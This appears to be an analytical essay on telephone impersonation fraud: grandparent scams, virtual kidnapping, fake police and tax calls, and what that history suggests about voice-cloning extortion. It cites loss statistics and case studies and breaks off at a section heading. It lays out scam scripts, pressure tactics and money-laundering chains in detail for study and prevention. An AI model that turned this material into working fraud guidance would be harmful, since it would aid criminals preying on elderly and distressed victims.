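# What the history of telephone impersonation fraud predicts about voice-cloning extortion

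## How a telephone impersonation fraud works and what a cloned voice changes

Telephone impersonation fraud means obtaining money by phone while pretending to be someone the victim trusts or fears. The caller may pretend to be a grandson in jail, a kidnapper holding a daughter, or a tax inspector with a warrant. Criminals have made these calls for decades using their own voices, often in teams and from a script. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Voice-cloning extortion is a demand for money that relies on such an imitation of someone the victim knows, who is supposedly in danger. Most of the fraud's methods are older than the software, so their history is evidence about which defences work. How much of that evidence applies to voice cloning depends on which parts of the call the imitation changes.

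### The stages of a call

The fraud has six stages: reach someone, claim an identity, create fear and secrecy, keep the victim from checking, take a payment, and move the money out of reach.

Reaching people used to be the expensive part of telephone impersonation fraud. In 1991 Timothy Camus, then a new Treasury investigator, pursued callers who posed as tax agents. Those callers dialled by hand and paid long-distance rates. From 2013, callers in India who posed as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had free internet calling and autodiallers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *How TIGTA stymied an IRS impersonation scam* (2018). They also used caller ID spoofing to make recipients' phones display the IRS's own toll-free number instead of the number they were calling from.

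The caller then assumes an identity. The Justice Department's *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational “Grandparent Scam”* describes how a ring in the Dominican Republic allegedly divided the work. "Openers" posed as the grandchild or another close relative. Once the victim believed the story, "closers" posed as defence lawyers, police officers or court staff and asked for cash. "Dispatchers" managed the couriers who collected it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, explains in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* that some callers get names and family details from social media or a hacked email account, while others guess. Older people in Hong Kong describe such guesses in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, including a caller who kept saying "mom, mom" to a woman who had no son.

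The caller frightens the victim and tries to keep them from checking the story. In the ring around Montreal that US prosecutors charged in 2025, callers said a grandchild had crashed a car and needed bail, and often added that a "gag order" forbade the grandparent to tell anyone. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) puts the losses at more than $21 million. A call to the family would expose the fraud, and the supposed gag order makes that call seem illegal. Kidnap callers prevent the same check by insisting that the victim stay on the line. Fake officials talk over questions and offer a quick settlement that expires when the call ends.

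Phone scammers follow scripts consistent enough for software to detect. Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, transcribed 341 calls (90 hours) between scammers and YouTubers who pretend to be victims. They fitted a statistical model to infer the stages of a call from its words, and it recovered the same sequences they had noticed by reading. A classifier could identify the type of scam from a single utterance 80 to 90% of the time. Only two of the calls involved a fake family member, so the finding is solid for fake officials and fake technical support, but extending it to fake grandchildren is an inference.

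The last two stages can take less than a day. In November 2014 a woman in Mississippi, whom the indictment calls Diana, withdrew $19,625 on the orders of a fake tax agent, bought 21 prepaid cards and read him the serial numbers. Within hours the ring had moved the money onto 12 reloadable debit cards registered under seven stolen identities. A man in Arizona used money from one card to buy money orders that same day, and the other 11 cards were empty by evening. People who receive, collect or forward stolen money for the organisers are called money mules. One Houston operation used at least 17 of them and replaced them often.

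### Three kinds of call, and which of them a clone serves

In a **family-emergency scam**, also called the grandparent scam, a caller claims to be a relative, or to speak for one, and begs for money after a supposed arrest or accident.

**Virtual kidnapping** is phone extortion in which the caller falsely claims to have kidnapped the victim's relative. It no longer requires a voice. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) describes a version that typically starts with a text message and uses altered social media photos as proof of life. The senders sometimes set the photos to expire before the victim can notice errors such as a missing tattoo.

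In **authority impersonation**, a caller poses as police, a tax office, a bank or another institution. The fraud can last far longer than a single call. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a catalogue of harms from synthetic speech, describes criminals who posed as Chinese police to target Chinese students in the United States. They called from spoofed numbers, showed false credentials, kept their victims under video and audio surveillance around the clock, and then extorted them.

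Cloning a known person's voice helps a scammer most when the victim treats a relative's voice as evidence, as with the opener's part in a family-emergency scam or the hostage's cry in a virtual kidnapping. The FBI now warns that kidnap callers may clone a relative's voice from short online clips, according to the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7. A clone adds little to authority impersonation, because the victim has never heard the officer before. The exception is an employee who knows the boss's voice and takes a payment order from it. Even in the family-emergency scam, the clone covers only the opening, because the closer, who asks for the money, plays someone the victim doesn't know.

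Voice cloning is also poorly suited to mass dialling. In ABC30's *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller*, FBI agent Erik Arbuthnot describes gangs that picked a city and cold-called hundreds of numbers until someone believed them. A gang that doesn't know who will answer can't have a clone of a relative's voice ready, so to use one it has to choose its victims first and find out who their relatives are.

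*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that bears on how much the voice matters when a caller claims to be an official. In 2017 an autodialler rang 3,000 staff phones at Arizona State University, in ten groups of 300, and asked for the last four digits of a Social Security number. When the recording claimed to come from the IRS, a synthetic voice apparently tricked 2 people in 300 and a human voice 6. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few cases the experiment could have missed a real advantage for the human voice. The claimed institution made a clear difference: 39 of 600 people fell for a fake university payroll office, against 3 of 600 for the IRS. The payroll calls also displayed a local area code, which may explain part of that difference, but when both kinds of call displayed one, the counts were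 still 21 and 6 out of 300. The experiment did not test a cloned voice of someone the staff knew, or a request for money.

### What a voice clone is and what it needs

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, made by software from a recording of that person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the usual two-part process. An encoder reduces the recording to a compact description of the voice, including its tone, accent, cadence and even breathing. A decoder then uses that description to turn new text, or a recording of somebody else speaking, into speech that sounds like the original person.

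The FTC tells consumers that a short clip from content posted online is enough to clone a voice. *Confucius4-TTS* (August 2026), a research system, copies a voice without a transcript of the clip and reproduces it in other languages. Adding a transcript raised its score for likeness to English speakers only from 0.700 to 0.715. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six commercial providers took no basic steps to prevent cloning without consent.

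A cloned voice gives the caller the sound of a relative, but not the relative's phone number, memories, or way of talking to their parents. One of the Hong Kong interviewees dismissed a caller posing as their son because the real son speaks Shanghainese at home. A voice-cloning system that can switch languages does not help a fraud ring that does not know which language the son would use.

### The return per call

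A simple model shows where cloning and the various countermeasures act. What a ring earns on an average call is

a · p · L · (1 − s) − c

| Term | Meaning | Countermeasures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| a | share of calls that someone answers | caller ID authentication, call blocking |
| p | share of those answering who pay | recognising fake voices, codewords, calling back, public warnings |
| L | average payment | limits on transfers and gift-card purchases |
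| s | share of the money that others stop or recover | bank checks, payment delays, arrests of couriers |
| c | cost of a call | number shutdowns, raids on call centres, controls on phones in prison |

The formula does not include bank refunds to victims, because a refund moves the loss from the customer to the bank while the ring keeps the money. Refunds affect the ring only if the prospect of paying them leads banks to stop more payments, which raises s.

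TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2017), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, gives figures for the US tax scam from October 2013 to September 2017. The agency logged more than 2.1 million contacts from people who had received a call, and about 12,027 victims reported losing a combined $60.7 million. If each contact counts as an answered call, so that a is 1, and s is zero, then p is about 0.57%, L is about $5,050, and the callers took about $29 per reported contact, before costs.

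People reported only a small share of these calls, however. Once investigators began blocking numbers, they stopped over 2 million calls in two and a half months, nearly as many as people had reported in four years. In a Colorado survey by the AARP Foundation, part of the US association for older people, 63% of residents over 50 had received one of these calls. More than 100 million Americans are over 50, so if Colorado was typical, the callers reached some 60 million people in that age group alone, about thirty times the number of reported contacts.

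The losses are incomplete too. According to prosecutors, one ring of ten people collected over $8.8 million from more than 7,000 victims, equal to well over half the national count of reported victims. Its victims lost about $1,260 each, a quarter of the national average, which suggests that people who lose less are less likely to report it. The federal indictment of the Indian call centres cites "hundreds of millions of dollars" in losses, some of it from other scripts, when victims had reported $61.9 million. If the true loss was $300 million and the callers reached 60 million people, the return was $5 per person. The $29 figure is useful for showing how the terms interact, but it is probably far too high as an estimate of what a call earned.

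A cloned voice might roughly double p, though the evidence supports this only as a figure to experiment with. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of one scripted call each. Across all the scam scripts, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, compared with 36.1% for a cloned sister in distress. The increase can't all be attributed to the clone, because the script changed along with the voice. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, and how persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the caller seemed. Participants also knew they were in a survey and were only saying how they would respond.

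If p doubles, the return per reported contact rises from $29 to $58. If p stays the same and banks, shops and police stop or recover half the money, the return falls to about $14.50. If both happen, it stays at $29. Payment controls can therefore cancel the ring's gain from the clone without anyone detecting it. Victims are still worse off than before, because twice as many of them go through the call and pay, even if half the money comes back.

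Whether a lower return stops the calls depends on c, the cost of a call. If a call costs $1, a ring earning $29 per call can lose 96% of its receipts and still profit, while a ring earning $5 per call loses money if its receipts fall by more than 80%. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, and that three of the six AI voice systems they tested would make $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a ring would need between 226 and 655 days of non-stop calling to repay the cost of building the system. The human figure is a poor guide to call centres in India or the Dominican Republic, which did not pay US wages. The saving comes from automation rather than cloning, because a machine that holds the conversation saves wages whether or not it sounds like anyone the victim knows.

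### What counts as evidence that a measure worked

A countermeasure worked if it reduced the number of people who paid or the amount they lost. A fall in the number of calls is weaker evidence, because autodialled calls cost almost nothing and a ring can lose millions of unproductive ones while keeping those that bring in money. Counts of "prevented" cases are weaker still, because each one depends on a guess about what the victim would have done. Camus said of the blocked calls, "We'll never know how many people were protected".

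The tax scam also shows how hard it is to tell which measure worked when several run at once. TIGTA credits all its efforts together with a 90% fall in victims since the peak of the previous autumn. In the same document, the inspector general credits investigations and prosecutions with a fall of over 90% in calls. Arrests, call blocking, broadcast warnings and notices at shop counters were all running by then, and neither figure separates their effects. Measuring from the peak makes the effect even harder to judge, since almost any spike is followed by a fall. A convincing study needs a comparison group of similar people, banks or regions that did not get the measure or got it later.

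Reported loss, the money victims tell an authority they lost, omits every case that nobody reports. Wood and colleagues point to embarrassment, guilt and shame as reasons victims stay quiet. In one FBI inquiry into virtual kidnapping, investigators had identified at least 80 people who received calls, while an official put the number of calls in the thousands, according to Firstpost's *Police and US federal authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are becoming rampant*. If the share of victims who report stayed constant, reported losses would still show the trend. But a campaign that urges people to come forward can raise that share, so reported losses can rise in a year when actual losses fall.

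Displacement is the movement of fraud to another script, victim group or payment channel after one is closed. Gift-card losses may drop while the same callers collect money by courier instead, so total losses across channels are a better measure than losses in any one. When virtual kidnappers began calling in English in 2015, Arbuthnot described a wider pool of victims and named no countermeasure that had closed off the Spanish-speaking pool, so this change counts as growth rather than displacement.

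Results from before cloning also apply now only if the measure they tested does not rely on a feature of the call that cloning changes. Cloning changes how the supposed relative sounds, but not the displayed number, the instruction to tell no one, the courier who comes to the door or the bank transfer. Advice to listen for whether the caller really sounds like your grandson fails this test because it relies on the voice. A hold on large transfers passes, though whether such holds have ever reduced losses is a separate question.

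## How these scams spread before voice cloning

Japanese police have published annual losses from telephone impersonation fraud since 2004, long before a voice could be cloned from a short clip. Losses have risen steeply twice and fallen twice, and the callers have changed their main script, so the figures are a good record of what makes the fraud grow when callers have only their own voices.

### Japan's "It's me" calls

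Japan's Justice Ministry (法務省), in *詐欺事犯者の実態と処遇* (2021), dates the surge in these scams to about 2003. The caller opened with *ore, ore* ("it's me, it's me"), using an informal masculine word for "I". He didn't give a name, so a parent who guessed aloud which son was calling gave him one to use.

Later callers spread the story over two days. Maruyama (丸山, 2019), in *オレオレ詐欺をはじめとする特殊詐欺の被害防止対策等について*, describes the script as the National Police Agency knew it. On the first day the supposed son says he has a cold and a bad throat, which explains his voice, and has lost his phone, which explains the unfamiliar number. The next day he says he has put company money into shares, or lost a bag with a company cheque in it, and needs cash by evening. A second man may ring as the boss and offer to pay part of the money. Bank staff ask about large withdrawals, so the son tells the parent to say the cash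 is for a renovation or a death in the family. Then he says he can't come himself and sends a "colleague" to collect the money at the door. Because the son's phone is supposedly lost, a parent who tries to check the story rings the new number and reaches the caller again.

Police count these calls as part of "special fraud", which also covers fake officials, false bills and bogus refunds. Some cases begin with a postcard or an email, but most begin with a phone call (85.2% in late 2022, according to the National Police Agency (警察庁) in *特殊詐欺の手口と対策* (2023)). The table uses the agency's figures for 2013 to 2022. Figures for earlier years come from *平成27年の特殊詐欺認知・検挙状況等について*, the police report on 2015, and those for later years come from two Nippon.com articles, *Financial Losses Soar as Cases of Scams Jump in Japan* and *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*. The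 2023 row is worked back from the increases reported for 2024.

| Year | Reported loss (¥ billion) | Cases | Year | Reported loss (¥ billion) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 28.4 | 25,667 | 2015 | 48.2 | 13,824 |
| 2005 | 25.2 | 21,612 | 2016 | 40.8 | 14,154 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 19,020 | 2017 | 39.5 | 18,212 |
| 2007 | 25.1 | 17,930 | 2018 | 38.3 | 17,844 |
| 2008 | 27.6 | 20,481 | 2019 | 31.6 | 16,851 |
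| 2009 | 9.6 | 7,340 | 2020 | 28.5 | 13,550 |
| 2010 | 11.3 | 6,888 | 2021 | 28.2 | 14,498 |
| 2011 | 20.4 | 7,216 | 2022 | 36.1 | 17,520 |
| 2012 | 36.4 | 8,693 | 2023 | 45.3 | 19,038 |
| 2013 | 49.0 | 11,998 | 2024 | 71.9 | 21,043 |
| 2014 | 56.6 | 13,392 | 2025 | 142.3 | 27,832 |

The 2009 fall is the sharpest in the series. The Japan Times (2010) reported that police credited their own all-out campaign, backed by the banks. Officers were arresting organisers, cutting off phones and blocking accounts while bank staff questioned customers, so it is impossible to tell from the total which of these measures mattered.

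The improvement didn't last. By 2014 losses were twice those of 2004, from about half as many cases, because the average loss had risen from ¥1.1 million to ¥4.2 million. Part of the increase came from a change in counting, as police added further types of fraud to the total in February 2010. But the callers had also changed how they collected the money. *振り込め詐欺の現状と対策* (2010), from the Financial Services Agency (金融庁), already reported an increase in callers who posed as police or bank-association staff and took the victim's cash card. Callers seem to have moved away from bank transfers because the campaign had made them harder.

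Losses then halved between 2014 and 2021 while the number of cases rose slightly, so the average payment shrank. Losses have grown fivefold since 2021.

The 2026 figures are not comparable with those for earlier years. From 1 April police count fake-police calls separately from "It's me" fraud, and they have added investment and romance fraud on social media to the total, according to Gunma prefecture's statistics (群馬県, 2026). That addition alone would have raised the 2025 total from ¥142.3 billion to about ¥326 billion. In Tokyo, losses to special fraud rose 46% to ¥34.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo fraud losses surge 46% to staggering ¥34.4 billion* (2026), whose headline points to social-media scams. Telecompaper's *Japan ransomware attacks hit record in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national figure of ¥175.5 billion for the same half-year,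 but that figure covers internet-enabled fraud and is not a total for phone calls. Fraud in Japan was still growing in 2026, but neither figure shows how much phone impersonation grew.

### From relatives to police

The "It's me" category obscures a change in who the callers pretended to be. Police recorded 5,396 such cases in 2013 and 9,145 in 2018, then only 2,272 in 2020. Most of that last drop is due to relabelling. In 2020 police began separately counting cases in which callers, typically posing as police or bank staff, talked people out of their cash cards, and they recorded 4,135 of these. With the two categories combined, the fall from 2019 nearly disappears. Fake officials collecting cards thus accounted for about two-thirds of the cases that the old category would have included in 2020, so callers posing as sons had become much less dominant well before the recent surge.

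In that surge, callers pose as police officers and tell people that criminals have used their bank account, or that someone has taken out an illegal mobile phone contract in their name. Such cases more than quadrupled to 4,261 in 2024 and reached 11,014 in 2025, with losses of ¥100.5 billion. Total special fraud cases rose by 6,789 in 2025, and fake police accounted for 6,753 of that increase. Cases using all other scripts barely changed, from 16,782 in 2024 to 16,818 in 2025. So the new script mostly added victims, although fake-relative cases could have fallen while cases using other scripts rose.

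Police impersonation also takes far more from each victim, about ¥9.1 million per case against ¥2.5 million for everything else. According to The Japan Times, the fake officer claims he has to inspect all of the target's money for a laundering inquiry, and tells them to transfer their entire assets online to avoid arrest. A parent who believes he is rescuing a son pays only what the son supposedly needs.

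The victims have also become younger. People aged 65 or older made up 86.6% of individual victims of special fraud in 2022 and 51.3% in 2025. In the fake-police cases, people in their thirties were the largest group, with 2,239, followed by people in their twenties, with 1,718. Few people that age have a grown son who might call about embezzled company money, but a caller posing as a police officer can accuse anyone of a crime. People in their sixties and seventies still lost just over half of the total, presumably because they had more money.

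Scammers still impersonate relatives. Shiga prefecture's *特殊詐欺被害状況* (2026) lists 118 fake-police cases from January to July 2026 and 25 under what remains of the "It's me" heading, up from 89 and 1 a year earlier. The rise from 1 to 25 could be the start of a revival driven by cloned voices, but a single busy ring could also produce it in a small prefecture. The count doesn't include how the callers sounded.

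### Virtual kidnapping from Mexican prisons

Virtual kidnapping was at least two decades old when the FBI described its spread in 2017, and for most of that time it stayed in Mexico and the US states near the border. *We Have Your Daughter* (Kushner, 2022) traces it to street gangs and drug cartels, with callers and victims who spoke Spanish. Callers who targeted people in the United States either chose specific victims, such as doctors, or dialled areas where they hoped somebody would answer in Spanish.

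In 2015, English-speaking prisoners began making the calls. One of them, Ismael Brito Ramirez, grew up in Houston and learned English at school. After his deportation, he committed real kidnappings in Mexico and went to prison in Mexico City. FBI agent Arbuthnot explains in AARP's *FBI Officials Discuss Virtual Kidnappings* that a prisoner who spoke English no longer needed to look for Spanish-speaking victims. Ramirez and others picked an area code and dialled the numbers in order. They stood in prison hallways, wearing headphones and holding smuggled phones.

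The prisoners opened each call with a recording of a girlfriend, friend or relative in the United States screaming "Help me, Mommy!" They played the same few seconds to everyone who picked up. Some parents blurted out a name, such as Lisa, and the caller then claimed to be holding Lisa. He could often get a surname or an address from the panicking parent and look up the rest, while keeping the parent on the phone. One caller made a father in New Jersey read out the street names as he drove. The father ignored calls from his wife while she was speaking to their daughter, who was safe at college.

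Most calls failed. Arbuthnot estimates about a hundred failures for each complete success, and told ABC30 that the fraud only worked when the person who answered had a daughter who was out. Ransoms were also small. His investigation, Operation Hotel Tango, found more than 80 victims in four states, who lost just over $87,000 in total, or around $1,100 each. He estimates that a prisoner earns about $10,000 a month, which at $1,100 per payment would take nine payments and some 900 calls, or thirty a day. Arbuthnot thinks the callers are prisoners because a free man could probably find better-paid crime.

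Callers usually asked for $2,000 or less because wire-transfer rules triggered checks on larger sums sent to Mexico. To collect more, the ring had to put someone within reach of the American police. When a family near Houston turned out to have $25,000 in cash, the ring sent Ramirez's girlfriend, Yanette Rodriguez Acosta, to pick it up from a school rubbish bin, and the school's cameras recorded her truck.

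### Germany, Taiwan and South Korea

The German *Enkeltrick*, or grandchild trick, relies on the victim guessing who is calling, as the Japanese "it's me" call does. By the usual account, it developed in the late 1990s. Callers, many of them in Poland, searched the phone book for old-fashioned first names, opened with some version of "guess who's calling" and sent a courier for the cash. In a later version, the *Schockanruf* or shock call, a sobbing "daughter" says she has caused a fatal crash, then passes the phone to a fake policeman or prosecutor who demands bail.

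Phone-fraud groups from Taiwan spread these scams from country to country. In the early 2000s they set up call centres in the Chinese province of Fujian and rang people in both Taiwan and China. South Korea had its first known cases in 2006, from callers in China who posed as tax officials and later as prosecutors. The callers were often ethnic Koreans from north-eastern China who spoke the language. After Taiwan and China agreed in 2009 to cooperate against crime, groups moved on to South-East Asia and beyond. This history comes from commonly repeated police and press accounts rather than a loss series like Japan's, so the accounts illustrate how the fraud spread, but we can't use them to measure what drove it.

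### What made the fraud spread

These scams all depend on cheap calls. Ramirez needed only smuggled phones and unlimited time. The Japanese ring called victims in Japan through an internet calling app until Philippine immigration officers raided its base in 2019, and it may be linked to losses of more than ¥6 billion. The Fukuoka prefectural police (福岡県警察) report in *令和７年中のニセ電話詐欺の認知状況等について* (2026) that about 60% of the numbers fraudsters used there in 2025 were international.

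But cheap calls alone don't explain the timing, because calls were already cheap in 2009, when Japanese losses fell by two-thirds, and in the years after 2014, when losses halved.

Scripts explain more of how these scams spread. Japan's National Police Agency says that rings constantly revise their manuals after each failure and success. It also says that callers practise on the public for hours every day, while nearly every victim is facing a real fraud call for the first time. A fake policeman questioned by investigators for Ibaraki prefecture's *ニセ電話詐欺の犯人に聞いてみた* made up to 200 calls a day. He had answers ready for likely questions, noted what he had told each person to avoid contradicting himself, and replayed recordings of failed calls. Once someone was close to paying, he kept them on the phone until the money was sent. Little of this depends on who is calling, so a new recruit can take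 over a script that already works.

It also means the public learns about a script after the rings have moved to another. Shiga's police (滋賀県警察), in *特殊詐欺の被害者アンケートから判明した被害防止のポイントについて* (2023), asked 104 of the previous year's victims whether they had known about special fraud. One hundred had, but 77 of those had not known the particular method used on them.

Rings could only target countries whose language their callers spoke. Virtual kidnapping spread across the United States when prisoners who spoke like Americans joined in, and the Japanese rings took Japanese callers abroad. Officers detained 36 Japanese nationals in the Philippine raid, and Aichi police arrested 29 more in 2025 over calls from Cambodia. A ring that wants to call Japan has had to find Japanese speakers willing to live in a compound. Software that can hold a spoken conversation in any language would remove that need even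 if it didn't imitate anyone. Judging by this history, that could matter more than imitating a particular person's voice.

The scams also need people to collect the money, and most of those caught are collectors. They made up about 60% of the 2,338 people Japanese police dealt with over special fraud in 2025, while only 69 were main perpetrators. Organisers recruit collectors through social-media adverts for "dark part-time jobs" and don't tell them who they are working for, so collectors who are arrested can't identify the organisers.

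The payment system determines how much a caller can get from one successful call. Rules on wire transfers to Mexico limited most ransoms to $2,000. In Japan, callers moved from asking for bank transfers to collecting cash cards and cash at the victim's door. Now a caller posing as a police officer can empty an account through online banking without sending anyone. In *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について*, Hyogo's police (兵庫県警察) report a sharp rise in losses through online banking in 2025, when the average loss per case in the prefecture nearly doubled to ¥4.37 million.

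### How often the voice was the obstacle

Before voice cloning, callers used simple tricks to keep a wrong voice from giving them away. One was to claim a cold, as in Maruyama's script. Kyoto's police (京都府警察) warned of a more elaborate version, in which a supposed hospital employee calls first to say that the son has had throat surgery and sounds different. Virtual kidnappers relied on crying, since few parents know what their child sounds like while screaming in terror. Kathie Gross, who told AARP about her call, believed throughout that the stranger she heard was her daughter Jordan. The New Jersey father was just as certain, and when his wife asked how he knew that their daughter had been kidnapped, he said he had spoken to her.

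Some victims noticed that the voice was wrong and paid anyway. An 85-year-old man told the National Police Agency that on the second call the voice didn't seem to be his son's. His wife was to have a cancer operation the next day. He thought of what would happen if it really was his son, and handed over ¥30 million. Japan Post Bank's *オレオレ詐欺（振込型）の犯罪事例* describes a woman in her fifties who raised the same doubt with the caller. The caller assured her that this wasn't an "It's me" scam. She reasoned that a criminal would never bring the subject up, and transferred ¥980,000 the following day. Police and banks choose such stories because they are striking, so we can't tell from them how common this is. But they show why a doubt may not be enough to stop a parent from paying, because wrongly refusing would mean abandoning a child, which is worse than losing money.

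Kitamura (北村, 2023), in *なお続くオレオレ詐欺の巧妙さ*, reports a 2018 police survey of 354 people who had paid someone posing as a relative. About 95% had believed that they would not, or probably would not, become victims. Of those, 57.0% said one reason was that they were confident they could recognise a family member's voice or a lie. That answer doesn't separate recognising voices from detecting lies, and people gave it after the fraud. Even so, hundreds of people were deceived by a stranger whose voice was not cloned, and many of them had expected to be able to tell the difference by ear.

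All this evidence comes from people who fell for the old calls, but the case for fearing voice clones depends on those who didn't. Kyoto's police asked some of them how they had recognized the scam. *第３回「守っＴｅｌテーマ」について* (2018) reports that some heard a voice nothing like their son's, even allowing for a cold. Others noticed that their son never calls himself *ore*, or knew that he was abroad on business. A clone would have removed only the first of these clues. The police published no counts, so we don't know what share of people were protected by the voice alone.

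Even if a wrong voice caused only a small share of failures, cloning could matter a great deal, because failures far outnumber payments. At Arbuthnot's rate of a hundred failures for each payment, the caller's takings would double if just one of those failures was caused by a wrong voice and a clone would have turned it into a payment. A clone would not help with people who have no daughter, or whose daughter is in the next room.

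One of Kushner's cases gives an idea of what a perfect imitation can do, because the voices in it were real. A caller separated a California mechanic and his wife at a hotel in Tijuana, convinced each that a cartel might kill the other, and had them call their families for ransom. Several relatives wired thousands of dollars, although one eventually went to the authorities. The couple were also terrified and could answer any question about themselves, which a clone can't do.

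The fraud's past growth, however, did not depend on familiar voices. English-speaking prisoners using a generic scream spread virtual kidnapping beyond Spanish speakers, and fake policemen whom the victims had never heard before accounted for most of Japan's record losses in 2025. Both reached people whom the earlier calls had missed. A clone also requires research on each family before the call. That research would not have been profitable for a prisoner dialling numbers in sequence, but it might well be for a ring that buys lists of families with their social-media accounts and has software do the matching.

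## How much voice-cloning extortion has been recorded

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, began counting complaints that mention artificial intelligence. It received 22,364 of them that year, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Most of that money was lost to investment fraud, though warnings about cloned voices now cite both totals. Victims of "distress" scams, the FBI's term for family-emergency scams, reported losing just over $5 million, about 0.56% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of all reported losses.

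| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Number | Reported loss ($ million) | Share of AI-related loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 20,877 | n/a |
| AI-related, all types | 22,364 | 893.3 | 100% |
| AI-related investment fraud | 4,356 | 632.0 | 70.7% |
| AI-related confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 19.0 | 2.1% |
| AI-related extortion | 1,764 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| "Distress" scams | not given | just over 5 | 0.56% |

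Even the $5 million may include losses that didn't involve cloning. The FBI gives the sum in a passage about AI and describes distress scams as using cloned voices, but it doesn't say that it excluded callers who used their own voices. *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions*, by the Florida broadcaster WFTV, reports more than $5 million in losses to AI voice cloning without noting that uncertainty. It credits the security company Trend Micro, though the sum matches the FBI's.

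The figure could also be too low, because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. Grandparent scams count as confidence fraud, but a fake kidnapping could just as well count as extortion, which includes threats of physical harm. AI-related extortion and AI-related confidence and romance fraud together total $22 million, most of it probably lost to other schemes. The AI-related crime types in the FBI's tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which is 8,868 complaints and $95 million short of its AI-related totals, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference. Even if the entire $95 million had gone to fake relatives or kidnappers, the total would be $117 million, under 0.6% of all reported losses.

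### How a complaint comes to be AI-related

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has shown that the criminals used it. The label depends largely on what victims suspect. A mother who heard a stranger screaming and later read about voice cloning may mention AI in her complaint, while a grandfather who mistook a perfect clone for a good mimic won't. The FBI acknowledges this kind of undercounting for investment fraud, where it thinks many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. Its figures don't show whether mistaken mentions of AI outnumber missed cases among distress calls.

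These figures also don't show a trend, since 2025 is the first year of the count. The available earlier figures are small too. InvestmentNews' *US seniors lost a reported $1.2B to investment fraud in 2023* reports that the FBI received 200 complaints about grandparent scams from people over 60 that year. Cloning software was already available by then, so this isn't a clean baseline. A better comparison is the ring around Montreal, which used the old grandparent script. US prosecutors attribute more than $21 million to it over its lifetime, about four times what the whole country reported losing to distress scams in 2025.

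Broader categories don't show distress calls growing faster than other fraud either. Among people over 60, losses to confidence and romance fraud rose 50% in 2025, while losses to all crimes rose 59%. Romance fraud dominates that category, so it could hide a rise in calls from people posing as grandchildren. *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), from the National Consumers League, a US advocacy group, has a narrower category for people posing as family or friends. These cases made up 1.62% of the League's complaints, down 1.27% from the year before, and the median loss was $434. But the League handles so few complaints that this is probably only about two dozen cases.

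Other official totals are less useful because they combine different scams or don't separate cloned voices from imitated ones. The FTC (2026) counted over a million impostor reports and $3.5 billion in losses for 2025, including fake banks and fake toll collectors as well as fake relatives. Japan's police classify calls by the role the caller plays, so they count a son's cloned voice and an imitation of it together. The FBI's figure can't be applied to Canada, Britain or Australia, where victims report to different bodies under different categories.

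### A five-hour call in California

Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, lost $5,400 to a fake kidnapping on 14 May 2026. The story was still circulating in October, when WTKG's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) stated as fact that her daughter's voice had been cloned. The fullest account is her written testimony to the US Senate, *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026).

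A man rang Del Mastro at 10:22 from a number with a local area code and asked who she was. He said he had her daughter, and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then Del Mastro heard a woman crying and saying sorry. "IT WAS HER VOICE", she writes. The man said the daughter had seen a cocaine deal and that his boss wanted $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the line for about five and a half hours and listened in while she stood at shop counters. She sent $2,000 and then $500 to Mexico. Her husband joined her and sent $1,700, and then $1,200 after they bargained the man down from $2,000. About four hours in, she heard the voice again, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". The man later said he had released the daughter outside a Walmart, but Del Mastro found nobody there and rang her daughter, who was at work.

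There is good evidence for most of this. Del Mastro photographed receipts for her transfers, her husband took part, and the daughter answered her own phone. Quigley (2026) reported for the television station KGO, in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, that police in Martinez had opened an investigation. But the cloning is an inference from how the voice sounded. Neither Del Mastro's testimony nor KGO's report mentions a recording of the call or an analysis of the audio.

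The details of the call don't show whether the voice was cloned. The man began by asking Del Mastro who she was, as someone dialling numbers at random would, which counts against a clone. In her account, the voice spoke only a few words of apology each time, which almost any daughter might say. The question about panic attacks may mean that the ring had studied the family, which would make a clone more plausible. It may also have been a guess that gave her a reason for the voice to sound strange, as the supposed son's cold did in Japan.

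Other people who recorded the case increasingly stated as fact the inference that the scammers had used AI. KGO did so in May, but its expert, Erin West of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, is quoted only on what cloning software can do in general. Leib's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) was more careful, at least in its headline, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* uses "reportedly". But an AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) calls it "a clear case". By July, the witness list for the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) described Del Mastro as a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". All these entries rest on what one family heard, so a researcher who treated them as separate confirmations would be counting the same evidence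 several times.

### Why a victim's certainty doesn't prove cloning

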